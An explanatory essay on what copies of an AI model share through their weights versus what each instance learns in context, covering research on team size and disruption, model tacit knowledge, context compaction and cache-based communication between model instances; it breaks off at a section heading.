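# What copies of an AI model share through their weights, and what each learns in its own context

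## Background: where AI copies keep knowledge, and why team size matters in science

A company that has trained a large language model can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. Suppose a hundred copies of one model start work one morning on the same research problem. They need to train a small speech-recognition system, but the training runs keep failing after a few hours. By evening, one copy has found the cause. Whenever a run restarts after an interruption, a script in this project resets the learning rate (which controls how far each training step changes the system) to its high starting value, and the run never recovers.

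The other ninety-nine copies already know what a learning rate is, that a wrong one can wreck a run, how to read the project's code, and which causes an engineer would usually check first. They do not know that this script has this fault, or which other explanations the successful copy tried and dropped during the day, so some of them may spend the night trying those again. Any of them could find the fault, since all have the same abilities, but until they do or someone tells them, only the successful copy knows about it.

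The knowledge that all hundred copies share is in the model's *weights*, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are the same in every copy and, in ordinary use, do not change while a copy works. An *instance*, or copy, is one running session of the model, with its own task and history. Its *context* is the text and other input that it can attend to at a given moment, including its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its experiments, and its own earlier work. The discovery about the restart script is in one instance's context. That instance can also save it to *external memory*, meaning files, notes or databases outside the model, but the other ninety-nine cannot use it until they read it into their own contexts. The copies are roughly like a hundred people who had identical memories up to this morning and then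 went into separate rooms.

*Tacit knowledge*, a term from the study of human work, is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. An engineer uses it when she glances at a chart of a training run and feels that something is wrong well before she can say what. People usually acquire it by working next to someone who has it, which is one reason to think that a research group's size might affect its research.

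### Team size and the disruption score

The best-known evidence that team size matters comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019). The study analysed more than 65 million works from 1954 to 2014: some 42 million journal articles, 5 million US patents and 16 million software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It aimed to separate two kinds of contribution that citation counts lump together, and illustrated the difference with two physics papers cited about equally often. A 1987 paper on self-organized criticality opened a new line of research, and most later authors cite it without citing the work it drew on. A 1995 paper reported the first experimental evidence of Bose–Einstein condensation, which theorists had proposed in the 1920s, and later authors almost always cite Bose and Einstein along with it.

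The disruption score, which Wu and colleagues took over from earlier work on patents, turns this difference into a number. Take a paper, and collect all later works that cite either the paper or anything in its reference list. Let n_i be the number that cite the paper and none of its references, n_j the number that cite both, and n_k the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

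The score runs from −1 (every later work cites the paper together with its references) to 1 (every later work cites the paper alone). If six later works cite only the paper, two cite both and twelve cite only the paper's references, D is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. The criticality paper scores 0.86, which puts it in the top 1%. The condensation paper scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%, but one of its authors won a Nobel Prize for it, so a low score doesn't mean the science is bad. To check the measure, Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive papers in their fields. The average score of those papers was in the top 2%.

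In all three datasets, the disruption score falls as teams grow. From one member to fifty, the average work drops by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among single-author papers, 8.6% rank in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. If team size made no difference, both figures would be 5%. The paper's much-repeated statement that solo papers are 72% more likely to be highly disruptive compares 8.6% with that 5% baseline. Citations rise with team size, and ten-author teams produce about 50% more top-cited papers than their share would predict. Individual scientists' work also scores lower on disruption when they work in larger teams, so the decline does not come merely from different people choosing different teams.

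The only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the database covers only journals. Machine learning researchers also publish mainly at conferences, so we can learn little from the 2019 result about the kind of research in the opening example, even if we accept the measure.

The main objection to it concerns the length of reference lists. A paper with more references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them. That raises n_k, which pushes the score towards zero, and it also moves some works from n_i to n_j. Larger teams write longer reference lists, and both lists and teams have grown over the same decades. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested the effect of list length using a journal that published articles in two formats. Articles in the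 long online format had 39% more references on average but nearly the same team sizes and citation counts. Their scores were closer to zero, and the longer lists accounted for the whole difference. The researchers then fitted a regression to 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for references and citations, and found that the score rose slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and teams of 25. They also objected to the use of percentiles, because most papers score so close to zero that a minute change in the score moves a paper many places in the ranking.

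Lin, Li and Wu (2025), a group that includes the first author of the 2019 study, replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the results differ because of how long citations are counted. Petersen and colleagues had counted them for five years after publication, but small teams' papers tend to attract attention late. Lin and colleagues ran the same regressions, with the same controls for reference length and citations, and found the same upward slope at five years but a downward slope with windows of ten years or more. To rule out a difference between generations of papers, they took 676,831 papers from a single year, 2005, and saw the same change between the five-year and twenty-year scores.

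Two outside researchers, Leibel and Bornmann (2025), then ran 320 versions of the analysis on 108,322 papers in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*. They tried every combination of their choices for the definition of the score, the citation window, the controls and the treatment of outliers. The effect of team size was significantly negative in 222 versions, significantly positive in 38 and not significant in 60. They concluded that the negative effect is robust but so small that "its practical relevance seems questionable".

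In October 2026, Huang and Xie (2026) reported in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that disruption increases with team size. They first replicated the original decline in a set of 47 million papers. Then they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as short as those of single authors, and recalculated the disruption score. The score now rose with team size at every citation window from two to thirty years, which makes it hard to attribute the whole dispute to the choice of window. They concede that deleting references changes more than the length of the list, and they present the exercise as a diagnosis of the score, without making a causal claim.

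Huang and Xie also propose a new score, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it identifies prize-winning papers far more reliably than the old score does. I would not rely too heavily on that last result, if only because most prize-winning papers are highly cited.

A paper with many more citations than any of its references will usually score high on the new measure because of how the measure is calculated. Larger teams collect more citations, which may explain part of the upward slope.

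Researchers have not yet settled whether any of these scores captures what scientists mean by a disruptive discovery. In *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) plan to ask immunologists which discoveries transformed their field and compare the answers with the scores. They note that nobody has yet shown which variant of the index is best. For now, the raw decline is easy to reproduce, but the effect that remains after correction is small in most analyses, and its sign is uncertain.

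### Two candidate explanations

If small teams do have an advantage, its cause matters for AI copies. One possible cause is that members of a small, close-knit team share tacit knowledge. They have watched each other work, know which results to distrust, and often understand each other without a full explanation. Another is that large teams spend much of their effort on communication, because the number of pairs who may need to talk grows faster than the number of people. Both causes can apply at once, since people who share little tacit knowledge have more to explain to each other.

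Neither follows from the citation result, because Wu and colleagues had data on team size and citations but not on what team members knew or how long they spent in meetings. They suggest other explanations. They point to experiments in which people in larger groups produce fewer ideas and reject outside views more often. They also note that large teams need steady funding, which gives them more to lose from failure and more reason to choose safe projects. Hierarchy may also play a part. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022) found that teams with a tall hierarchy produce less novel and shorter-lived work than flat ones, though it leaves unclear whether the hierarchy is a cause or a result of that difference.

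One finding in the 2019 data sits awkwardly with both candidates. Small teams with grants from large public funders scored no higher than large teams. A grant does not take away a small team's shared know-how, and it does not multiply the number of colleagues to keep informed. If those were the main sources of the advantage, one would expect funded small teams to keep most of it. Wu and colleagues suspect cautious reviewers, or proposals that tie a team to a plan, and either would fit better with an explanation from risk. (Funders may also simply choose a different sort of small team.)

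If small teams do well because their members share know-how, a thousand copies of one model might start with the kind of know-how that a human team of four builds up over years. If the burden of communication holds large teams back, copies might have less of it. But if small teams do well because they take risks that large organizations avoid, identical weights don't help, and a thousand copies following one cautious plan could behave much like a large laboratory.

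### The strongest claim for copies

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives a bold account of what copies could do. It describes a future company where every job, from engineer to chief executive, is filled by AI systems that can do basically anything a human can. Patel argues that people who think about such systems focus too much on how smart each one will be and too little on the consequences of their being digital.

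The argument is that a firm could copy AI workers, whereas today it has to find and train talented people one at a time. With an AI equivalent of its best engineer, a firm could run a million copies that all have that engineer's skills, judgment and tacit knowledge. It could also copy whole teams, so that a small group that has worked well together could take on a thousand projects at once. On this view, a firm would no longer have to choose between the closeness of a small team and the capacity of a large one.

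Patel expects that after the copies separate, they will share what they learn through *latent representations*, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes its input, whereas today's systems mostly exchange text. He predicts that this will nearly eliminate miscommunication. He also imagines "mega-Sundar", a central model named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that repeatedly sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn. It might absorb this knowledge through written summaries, shared latent representations, or direct edits to its weights. In such a firm, every copy would know about the fault in the restart script almost as soon as one of them found it.

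These claims have to be judged separately. The claim that an exact copy preserves whatever the weights contain is close to a truism. How much of an expert's unwritten know-how gets into the weights is a separate question, and copying cannot add what training left out. The claims about exchange and reabsorption concern knowledge that arises later, in separate contexts, and they depend on methods that have to work in practice. The essay also describes the exchange of latent representations as lossless between exact copies, yet it expects many of the firm's workers to be distilled versions, which are specialized models trained to reproduce part of what a larger one can do. Those versions would have different weights, and one model's internal numbers may not mean the same thing in another.

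Patel calls the essay loose speculation and gives a 25% chance that it roughly describes how such firms will work. In a note, he also offers a reason to doubt that richer exchange is always better. Models now communicate in *tokens*, the words and word fragments they read and write, and he suggests that firms may want to keep some discrete code like this, though it need not be a human language. Fitting a thought into a few tokens forces the sender to work out what the insight was. In the example of the failing training runs, the other ninety-nine instances mostly need one sentence about the restart script, which could be hard to find in a complete record of the day's internal states. But that sentence would not tell them which explanations the first instance had already ruled out.

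## What shared weights give every copy

An operator starts another copy of a model by loading the same weights onto more chips. The new copy can immediately do whatever those weights make possible, so none of the hundred copies in the opening example had to be taught about learning rates.

The weights come from training. In the first and longest stage, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The model learns facts and rules without anyone entering them one at a time, because they improve its predictions. It predicts the word after "The Eiffel Tower is in" better if its weights hold the tower's location, and it predicts the next line of a program better if it can follow what the program does. In later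 stages, developers train the model on examples and ratings of good answers, which shapes how it writes and what it treats as important.

Some of what the weights hold looks more like judgement than information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for reading certain internal patterns in the company's model, Claude. Each pattern corresponds to a word the model might use later. When Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the pattern for "ERROR" became active. This at least resembles the engineer's reaction to a bad training chart.

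The later stages of training change such reactions. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without knowing the danger. In the finished model, the patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" were active while it was still reading the message. Before those later stages, they appeared only once the model began to write its reply.

A new copy has all of this from the start. It also has the original's errors and usual first guesses, which is one reason copies tend to have the same ideas.

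### Knowledge that a model uses but cannot state

If the weights held only things that a model can say, copying them would be a fast way to hand over a very large manual. They seem to hold more than that. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the internal steps by which a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it. (The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so this may not be the whole story either.)

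In a later experiment, Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The skill of writing Spanish evidently doesn't depend on the pattern Claude uses to report which language it is reading. Patterns that Claude can report on make up less than a tenth of its internal activity.

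*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule, where the rule is written down inside the system, as in a database, and mere conformity, where the system's behaviour happens to fit the rule. For example, a program that tells cats from dogs may conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", and its answers on ordinary pictures don't reveal which rule it uses. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same difficulty about human grammar. Many sets of rules describe how people speak, so it is hard to say that one of them guides a speaker who cannot state it.

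Davies's answer is to look at causes inside the system. He sets three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as sentences do.
- *Causal systematicity*: inputs that share a meaning go through a common internal cause. One mechanism should be at work in both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to". A system that had memorized each sentence separately would have a different mechanism for each.
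- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that share a meaning also share some internal property, which sends them to that common mechanism.

We can then answer Quine's question by experiment. Altering the common cause should change every answer that depends on it, whereas in a system of memorized sentences only one answer would change.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no identical property. Budding replies that this requirement is too strict. Language models turn words into lists of numbers that are close together when the words have similar meanings, and she argues that this closeness is enough to send related inputs down the same path. Her main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language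 model, to change single facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts alone.

That result supports the second condition fairly directly and is stronger than the argument for loosening the third, but the evidence is still thin. Some edits changed things they weren't meant to or failed to generalize. Hase and colleagues (2023) also found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so the original tracing may not show where a fact is stored. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and notes that it comes from one old model.

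Budding also uses "tacit" in a different sense from the one that matters in a laboratory. For Davies, a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location is tacit because no observer can read it off the weights, although the model will state it when asked. The engineer's feel for a training chart is tacit because she can't put it into words. Budding's argument makes it plausible that unwritten rules can drive what a model does, but the addition example is better evidence for rules that the model also can't state.

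Other philosophers reject the idea that language models have knowledge. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that a language model is a tool, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who build and use it, just as a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. They add that prediction alone cannot give an understanding of causes. Someone who repeatedly sees coloured lights on a wall go from green to yellow to red can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them.

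The first of these points makes little difference to copying. A second abacus works as well as the first, whether or not either knows anything. The point about causes could matter a great deal. Finding the fault in the restart script means working out what would happen if the script were different, and if training cannot supply that ability, copying cannot spread it. One reply is that instances today can do more than predict text. They can change a script, run it again and see what happens. Goddu and colleagues say that causal knowledge comes from noticing how one's own actions affect outcomes, but they deny that language models act at all, so this reply wouldn't satisfy them.

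Researchers disagree about how well models can report what drives their behaviour. In a rule-learning experiment in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, sorted objects very consistently with the rules it stated. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers this work, calls the overall evidence mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical and concludes that one popular type of test fails to show that a model's reports depend on anything beyond the input.

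An instance that can't explain how it adds would have trouble teaching its method to a person or a different model. This matters less between copies, because they already add the same way.

### What shared expectations save in a message

Information theory helps separate the communication that shared weights can save from the communication they can't. Suppose four faults cause failed training runs equally often: a reset learning rate, a damaged data file, a faulty chip and a lack of memory. One instance finds out which fault caused a particular failure and tells another instance. Identifying one of four equally likely causes takes two yes-or-no answers, or 2 bits.

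The message is longer, on average, if the receiver's expectations are wrong. An efficient code uses short messages for outcomes the receiver thinks likely and long ones for those it thinks unlikely. If the receiver gives an outcome probability q, the message for it takes log₂(1/q) bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over many messages.) Suppose the receiver gives a probability of 0.7 to the data file being at fault and 0.1 to each of the other faults.

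| Fault | How often it occurs | Receiver's expectation | Bits if expectations match | Bits with this receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged data file | 0.25 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Reset learning rate | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.32 |
| Faulty chip | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.32 |
| Lack of memory | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.32 |
| Average | | | 2 | 2.62 |

News of a damaged file is cheap for this receiver, but it arrives only a quarter of the time, and everything else costs more. The general rule is a standard identity. Let p be the probabilities that the sender expects, which in this example are also the true ones, and q those that the receiver expects. The average length of the message is the *cross-entropy* of p and q, and it has two parts:

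H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Summing over all outcomes, the three quantities are

H(p, q) = Σ p log₂(1/q)

H(p) = Σ p log₂(1/p)

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

H(p), the *entropy*, is the amount of news. D(p‖q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the amount added by the mismatch between the two parties' expectations. It is never negative and is zero only when the expectations are the same. In the example, 2.62 = 2 + 0.62.

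Two copies with the same weights and the same context would have matched expectations, which would save the 0.62 bits. The other 2 bits encode the finding itself, which the sender made today, so the sender has to send them however alike the two copies are.

Even the smaller saving depends on the shared expectations being right. If both copies give the data file a probability of 0.7 when the four faults are equally common, the average message still takes 2.62 bits, even though the copies agree perfectly. When training gives every copy the same mistaken guess, the truth is surprising to all of them and their messages get longer.

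Copies' expectations also diverge as they work. An instance that has spent the day ruling out hardware faults no longer expects what a fresh copy expects. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to the same questions before and after they debated, read about or researched a topic. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, the stated beliefs of OpenAI's GPT-5 had shifted by 54.7%. Those of xAI's Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political questions after it read long texts.

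Research, the activity closest to the work of the hundred copies, changed stated beliefs by much less than those headline figures, between 1.7% and 10.8% depending on the model. After the same research, the models' choices of action in test tasks shifted by between 8.1% and 24.7%. Geng and colleagues asked about politics and ethics, where a model may be easier to sway than on the cause of a software fault. They also compared each model with its earlier self, so the figures can't be converted into bits lost between two copies, but they do show that identical weights don't guarantee identical expectations.

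The four-fault example also uses invented numbers and does not measure what real models send each other. Instances usually write to each other in ordinary sentences, which are far from an efficient code. Shared expectations shorten such a message only if the sender relies on them to leave something out, such as an explanation of what a learning rate is.

### Where the stored knowledge stops

The weights contain no information about events after the last training run. Every copy depends on its context for anything more recent, such as the fault in the restart script.

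A model can have older knowledge in its weights and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished facts a model had encoded from facts it knew, which an ordinary quiz does not do. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as *known* if the model could answer four questions about it without that passage, two in each direction. For example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" asks for the club, and the reverse question gives the club and asks for the band. The model had to get more than half of its gradable answers right on at least one of two tasks for a fact to count as encoded, and on each of the four questions for it to count as known.

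GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. In a later summary, Calderon and Yona (2026) report that the two models still failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even when they could write out some reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because passing four questions is harder than passing one of two tasks. But models also recalled rare facts much less often than popular ones, despite encoding them nearly as often. They struggled to answer reverse questions in their own words, yet did as well on them as on direct questions when they could choose from a list, which suggests that they had encoded the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the question alone.

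In models built to reason before answering, doing so recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) gives two reasons: the extra tokens allow more internal computation, and the model can prompt itself by writing down related facts.

Copies with the same knowledge may therefore not all use it. All hundred copies may have in their weights the fact that a restart can reset a learning rate, while only the one that happened to open the right log file thinks of it. A message to the others would then partly remind them of something they already know.

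A model may also store the same thing several times without connecting the versions. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) studied this artificially by duplicating a model's vocabulary up to eight times. With eight vocabularies, the word "apple" had eight unlinked token numbers. Each ordinary training text used only one vocabulary, but the texts were otherwise of the same kind. A model that connected the vocabularies could learn the language once instead of eight times.

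The researchers trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to 0.98 billion weights. A model with 41.9 million weights needed 5.0 times as many training steps to reach the same prediction accuracy with eight vocabularies as with one. If it had shared nothing between vocabularies, each would have benefited from only an eighth of the data, so the figure could have been about eight. Models trained with more vocabularies also ended up less accurate.

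When Howe and Wingate gave all versions of a word the same starting numbers, the slowdown disappeared, so the networks were able to share, but ordinary training had failed to find the shared solution. Adding translations to the training data, with the same text in two vocabularies, helped surprisingly little. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but in most settings they got no better at predicting ordinary text. In the largest model, with eight vocabularies, the benefit appeared only once translations made up half of the training data.

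In a second experiment, a model with 35 million weights learned facts about 15,000 invented people from short biographies, question-and-answer pairs, or both. Both formats occur in real training data. After training on biographies alone, the model recalled 83.8% of the facts when it had to continue a biography. After training on both formats, it recalled 51.5% if each format had its own vocabulary and 18.8% if they shared one, as they normally do. In the shared-vocabulary case, it still answered nearly all the direct questions correctly. When it was trained on one format and tested on the other, its accuracy was about 0%. Howe and Wingate think that the two formats compete for limited room in the weights and that the question format gets more of it because it is less ambiguous.

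These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers chose the number of invented people so that the facts would strain the model's capacity. They warn that the effect may disappear in larger models. Anthropic found some evidence that it shrinks: the proportion of internal features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But Howe and Wingate cite tests by Goldman and colleagues (2025) in which leading models were asked in one language about facts that Wikipedia has only in another. The models consistently failed to recall these facts when they answered without reasoning first. Large models therefore seem to keep some of these divisions, though we can't tell how many from the small models' results. Running more copies wouldn't remove the divisions, because every copy has the same ones.

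## What one instance learns in its context, and how it can pass it on

The instance that found the fault in the restart script opened a log file, saw the learning rate jump after an interruption, and traced the jump to one line of code. None of this changed its weights. Its finding consists of tokens in its context and numbers the model computed from those tokens.

### From a token to later output

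The model turns each token it reads into a *vector*, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, it multiplies the vector by matrices of weights to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called *heads*, each with its own matrices. The more closely a later token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value it receives.

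Suppose the log contains the line "resumed at step 4000, learning rate 0.001", and a thousand tokens later the instance is writing down the cause of the failure. In each layer, the model compares the query q of the newest token with the key kᵢ of every token so far, and turns the results into shares aᵢ that add up to 1. If the vectors have length d,

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

The model then adds up the values in those proportions, Σ aᵢvᵢ, and uses the result to update the newest token's vector. After the last layer, it converts that vector into a probability for every possible next token. If the log line's tokens had large shares in the layers' sums, the diagnosis is more likely to include the words "learning rate".

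The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* and reuses them for each new token. By the tenth layer, a token's vector already includes information from the tokens before it, so the entry for "0.001" in this log differs from the entry for "0.001" in a textbook.

### Learning from the context compared with fine-tuning

Researchers call this use of new information *in-context learning*. The alternative, *fine-tuning*, trains the model further on the new information and so changes its weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using invented facts that the model could not already know. The team either put texts containing these facts into the model's context or fine-tuned it on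 them, then tested it on conclusions that follow from the texts but don't appear in them.

One set of texts contained 100 comparisons between imaginary things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model was then tested on whether glon are less dangerous than femp. Another set contained 69 syllogisms. A third, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, gave the names of fictional celebrities followed by their descriptions, and the model had to identify the name from the description. The largest set had 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects. The categories were structured like real ones but had nonsense names.

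With the celebrities in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always preferred names that had come after a description somewhere in the training texts. Context also gave better results than fine-tuning by a wide margin on the syllogisms, and by smaller margins on the imaginary comparisons and the articles. After fine-tuning on the articles, the model did draw some reversed conclusions, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported them. Neither method did well on categories about which the texts gave only one fact.

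Learning in context also had a weakness, because Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model, did worse with longer contexts. Partly for this reason, Lampinen and colleagues cut the documents in the context to an eighth for the largest sets. They also improved fine-tuning by having the model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences while the facts were in its context, and adding these to the training texts. Fine-tuning then did about as well as learning in context, and in many cases better.

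This makes the hundred copies' contexts a good first place to put a new finding. A copy that reads "the restart script resets the learning rate" in its context can probably also answer what resets the learning rate, while a copy fine-tuned on that sentence alone might not.

However, an instance won't necessarily use a text well just because it is in the context. *CL-bench* (2026) gave models 500 contexts with unfamiliar material and 1,899 tasks that depended on it. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models may do much better, but the result is a reason not to assume that an instance will make good use of a message it receives.

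### What disappears when a context is closed or summarized

When a session ends, the software that runs the model normally deletes the cache. If the successful instance closed without writing anything down, the hundred copies would have no more information about the restart script than when they started.

An instance can also lose what it has learned in the middle of a task, when its context fills up. The usual remedy is *compaction*, which *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) defines as replacing the history with a shorter version once it reaches a set fraction of the maximum length. Most agents have a model write the shorter version as a summary. This cuts the number of tokens by 90–99%, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and the information that is kept can differ from one run to the next. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) quotes a warning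 that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows its users after compaction: "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

*KVMem* (2026) argues that such a summary can't be safe, because two different histories can lead to the same summary and a later question may depend on the difference between them. Suppose that in one history the instance tested the data file and found it sound, while in another it looked only at the chips and the memory. "Checked the usual causes" is a fair summary of both, but an instance that has only this sentence can't tell whether the data file has been ruled out. A longer summary makes this problem less likely, but the model that writes it still has to guess which details will matter.

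In a small test, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 2,000 facts about drugs into Claude's context, compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length, and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered eight correctly and said it no longer had the other twelve. A list of separate facts is about the hardest thing to summarize, so a record of a day's work might lose less. Claude could also recognize what it had lost, because someone asked about it directly. But if the summarizing model introduces a mistake, nothing in the shortened context reveals it, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes.

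*You don't need long context* (2026) argues for keeping the whole record outside the context. If a program saves every message and lets the instance search them, any detail that compaction drops is still available. But the instance needs a reason to search, and one that reads "checked the usual causes" in a compacted summary may not think to look up whether those included the data file.

### Cache size and useful information

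A saved transcript takes up very little space, whereas the cache that a model computes from it is enormous. For every token, each head in each layer stores one key and one value, so the number of bytes per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token. For a context of 100,000 tokens, that is about 33 GB, while the text itself takes less than 1 MB. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with the same number and size of heads. Its cache takes 147,456 bytes per token, or about 15 GB for the same context.

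One might conclude that the cache contains tens of thousands of times as much information as the text. For a receiver with the same weights, it contains no more. The model computes the cache from the tokens by a fixed procedure, so another copy that reads the same transcript will arrive at the same cache, apart from small rounding differences. The cache saves the receiver the work of reading. (This assumes a complete transcript, including whatever the instance wrote to itself while reasoning.)

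A full context also contains less new information than its length suggests. In the earlier example with four possible faults, the finding is only 2 bits of information, even when it is stored in a 33 GB cache.

### Three channels between instances

An instance can pass on what it has learned by sending a text message, writing to a shared file, or using *cache transfer*, which means sending its cache entries to another instance instead of text.

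| Channel | What the sender does | What the receiver must do | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | Writes a report, one token at a time | Read the report into its context | Whatever the sender left out |
| Shared file | Saves notes, logs or code | Find the file, open the right part and read it | Whatever nobody saved, or the receiver doesn't look up |
| Cache transfer | Sends keys and values it has already computed | Load them in front of its own cache and continue from there | Nothing if the whole cache arrives intact, but people can't read the message |

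A text message suits the main finding because it reaches instances that didn't know there was anything to ask. The list of explanations that the successful instance tried and dropped fits better in a file, because it would distract most of the other ninety-nine instances but help one that later suspects the data file.

Cache transfer saves the time an instance would spend writing a text message. In one test, Qwen3-8B took a median of 73 seconds to generate three reports on a single chip. But a transferred cache takes up as much of the receiver's context as the original text did in the sender's. If ten instances each sent the cache of a 100,000-token context, the receiver would need room for a million tokens before it began its own work. Models also tend to become less accurate as their contexts grow.

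### CacheBack: sending only what the receiver needs

Much of the research on cache transfer starts from LatentMAS, a system by Zou and colleagues (2026). Its sender reasons in vectors for multiple steps, without choosing any tokens, then passes its entire cache to an identical copy. Zou and colleagues reported that the system was 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate than with text messages, and about four times as fast.

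Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, tried to keep the speed without filling up the receiver's context. In their method, CacheBack, the receiver sends the sender a question. The sender runs the question through the model after the text it has already read, and measures how strongly the question's tokens draw on each earlier position. It sends only the highest-ranking stretches of text, as vectors. The receiver processes these with its own weights instead of loading the sender's keys and values directly.

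They tested this on 50 questions, such as "What is the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states?" Three instances read different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens each, and a fourth had to answer from their messages. An answer counted only if it included every required item. For comparison, three instances of the same model saw the same question and wrote text reports, which could be much shorter than CacheBack's messages.

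| Model | Accuracy with text reports | Accuracy with CacheBack | Difference in points (95% interval) | Median time, text / CacheBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.7% | 55.3% | 14.7 (1.3 to 28.0) | 612 s / 192 s |
| Ministral 3 14B | 38.7% | 59.3% | 20.7 (8.7 to 32.7) | 1,537 s / 193 s |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0% | 59.3% | 7.3 (−3.3 to 18.0) | 603 s / 201 s |
| Nemotron Nano 2 12B | 38.7% | 50.0% | 11.3 (−0.7 to 24.0) | 131 s / 102 s |

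Two of the four intervals include zero, though the average gain of 13.5 points over all four models is clearly positive. Rossi and colleagues also picked the compression level in each row from seven they had tried. The Qwen3 result comes from messages that kept a quarter of the positions, and the model's accuracy at the other levels was between 23% and 50%.

Using the receiver's question to select passages made a large difference. When the senders kept one position in sixteen and selected passages with an unrelated question about a business loan instead, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. It was 19% with no messages.

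In a second test, four instances read successive quarters of a long document, and each passed a message to the next. Anything one instance left out was lost to the later ones. Qwen3's accuracy was 54.0% with CacheBack and 39.3% with text, although the 95% interval for the difference extends down to zero.

In the Wikipedia test, each of CacheBack's messages consists of passages from what the sender read, plus 40 positions of wordless reasoning. Rossi and colleagues point out that the sender could transmit those passages as token numbers, in far fewer bytes, and that an identical receiver would rebuild the same input vectors exactly. The text baselines were written reports, so the test mostly shows that long, well-chosen quotations can beat a summary and take less time to produce. It is not clear evidence that internal vectors work better than language, because plain-text excerpts might do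 nearly as well.

### When a transferred cache helps an identical copy

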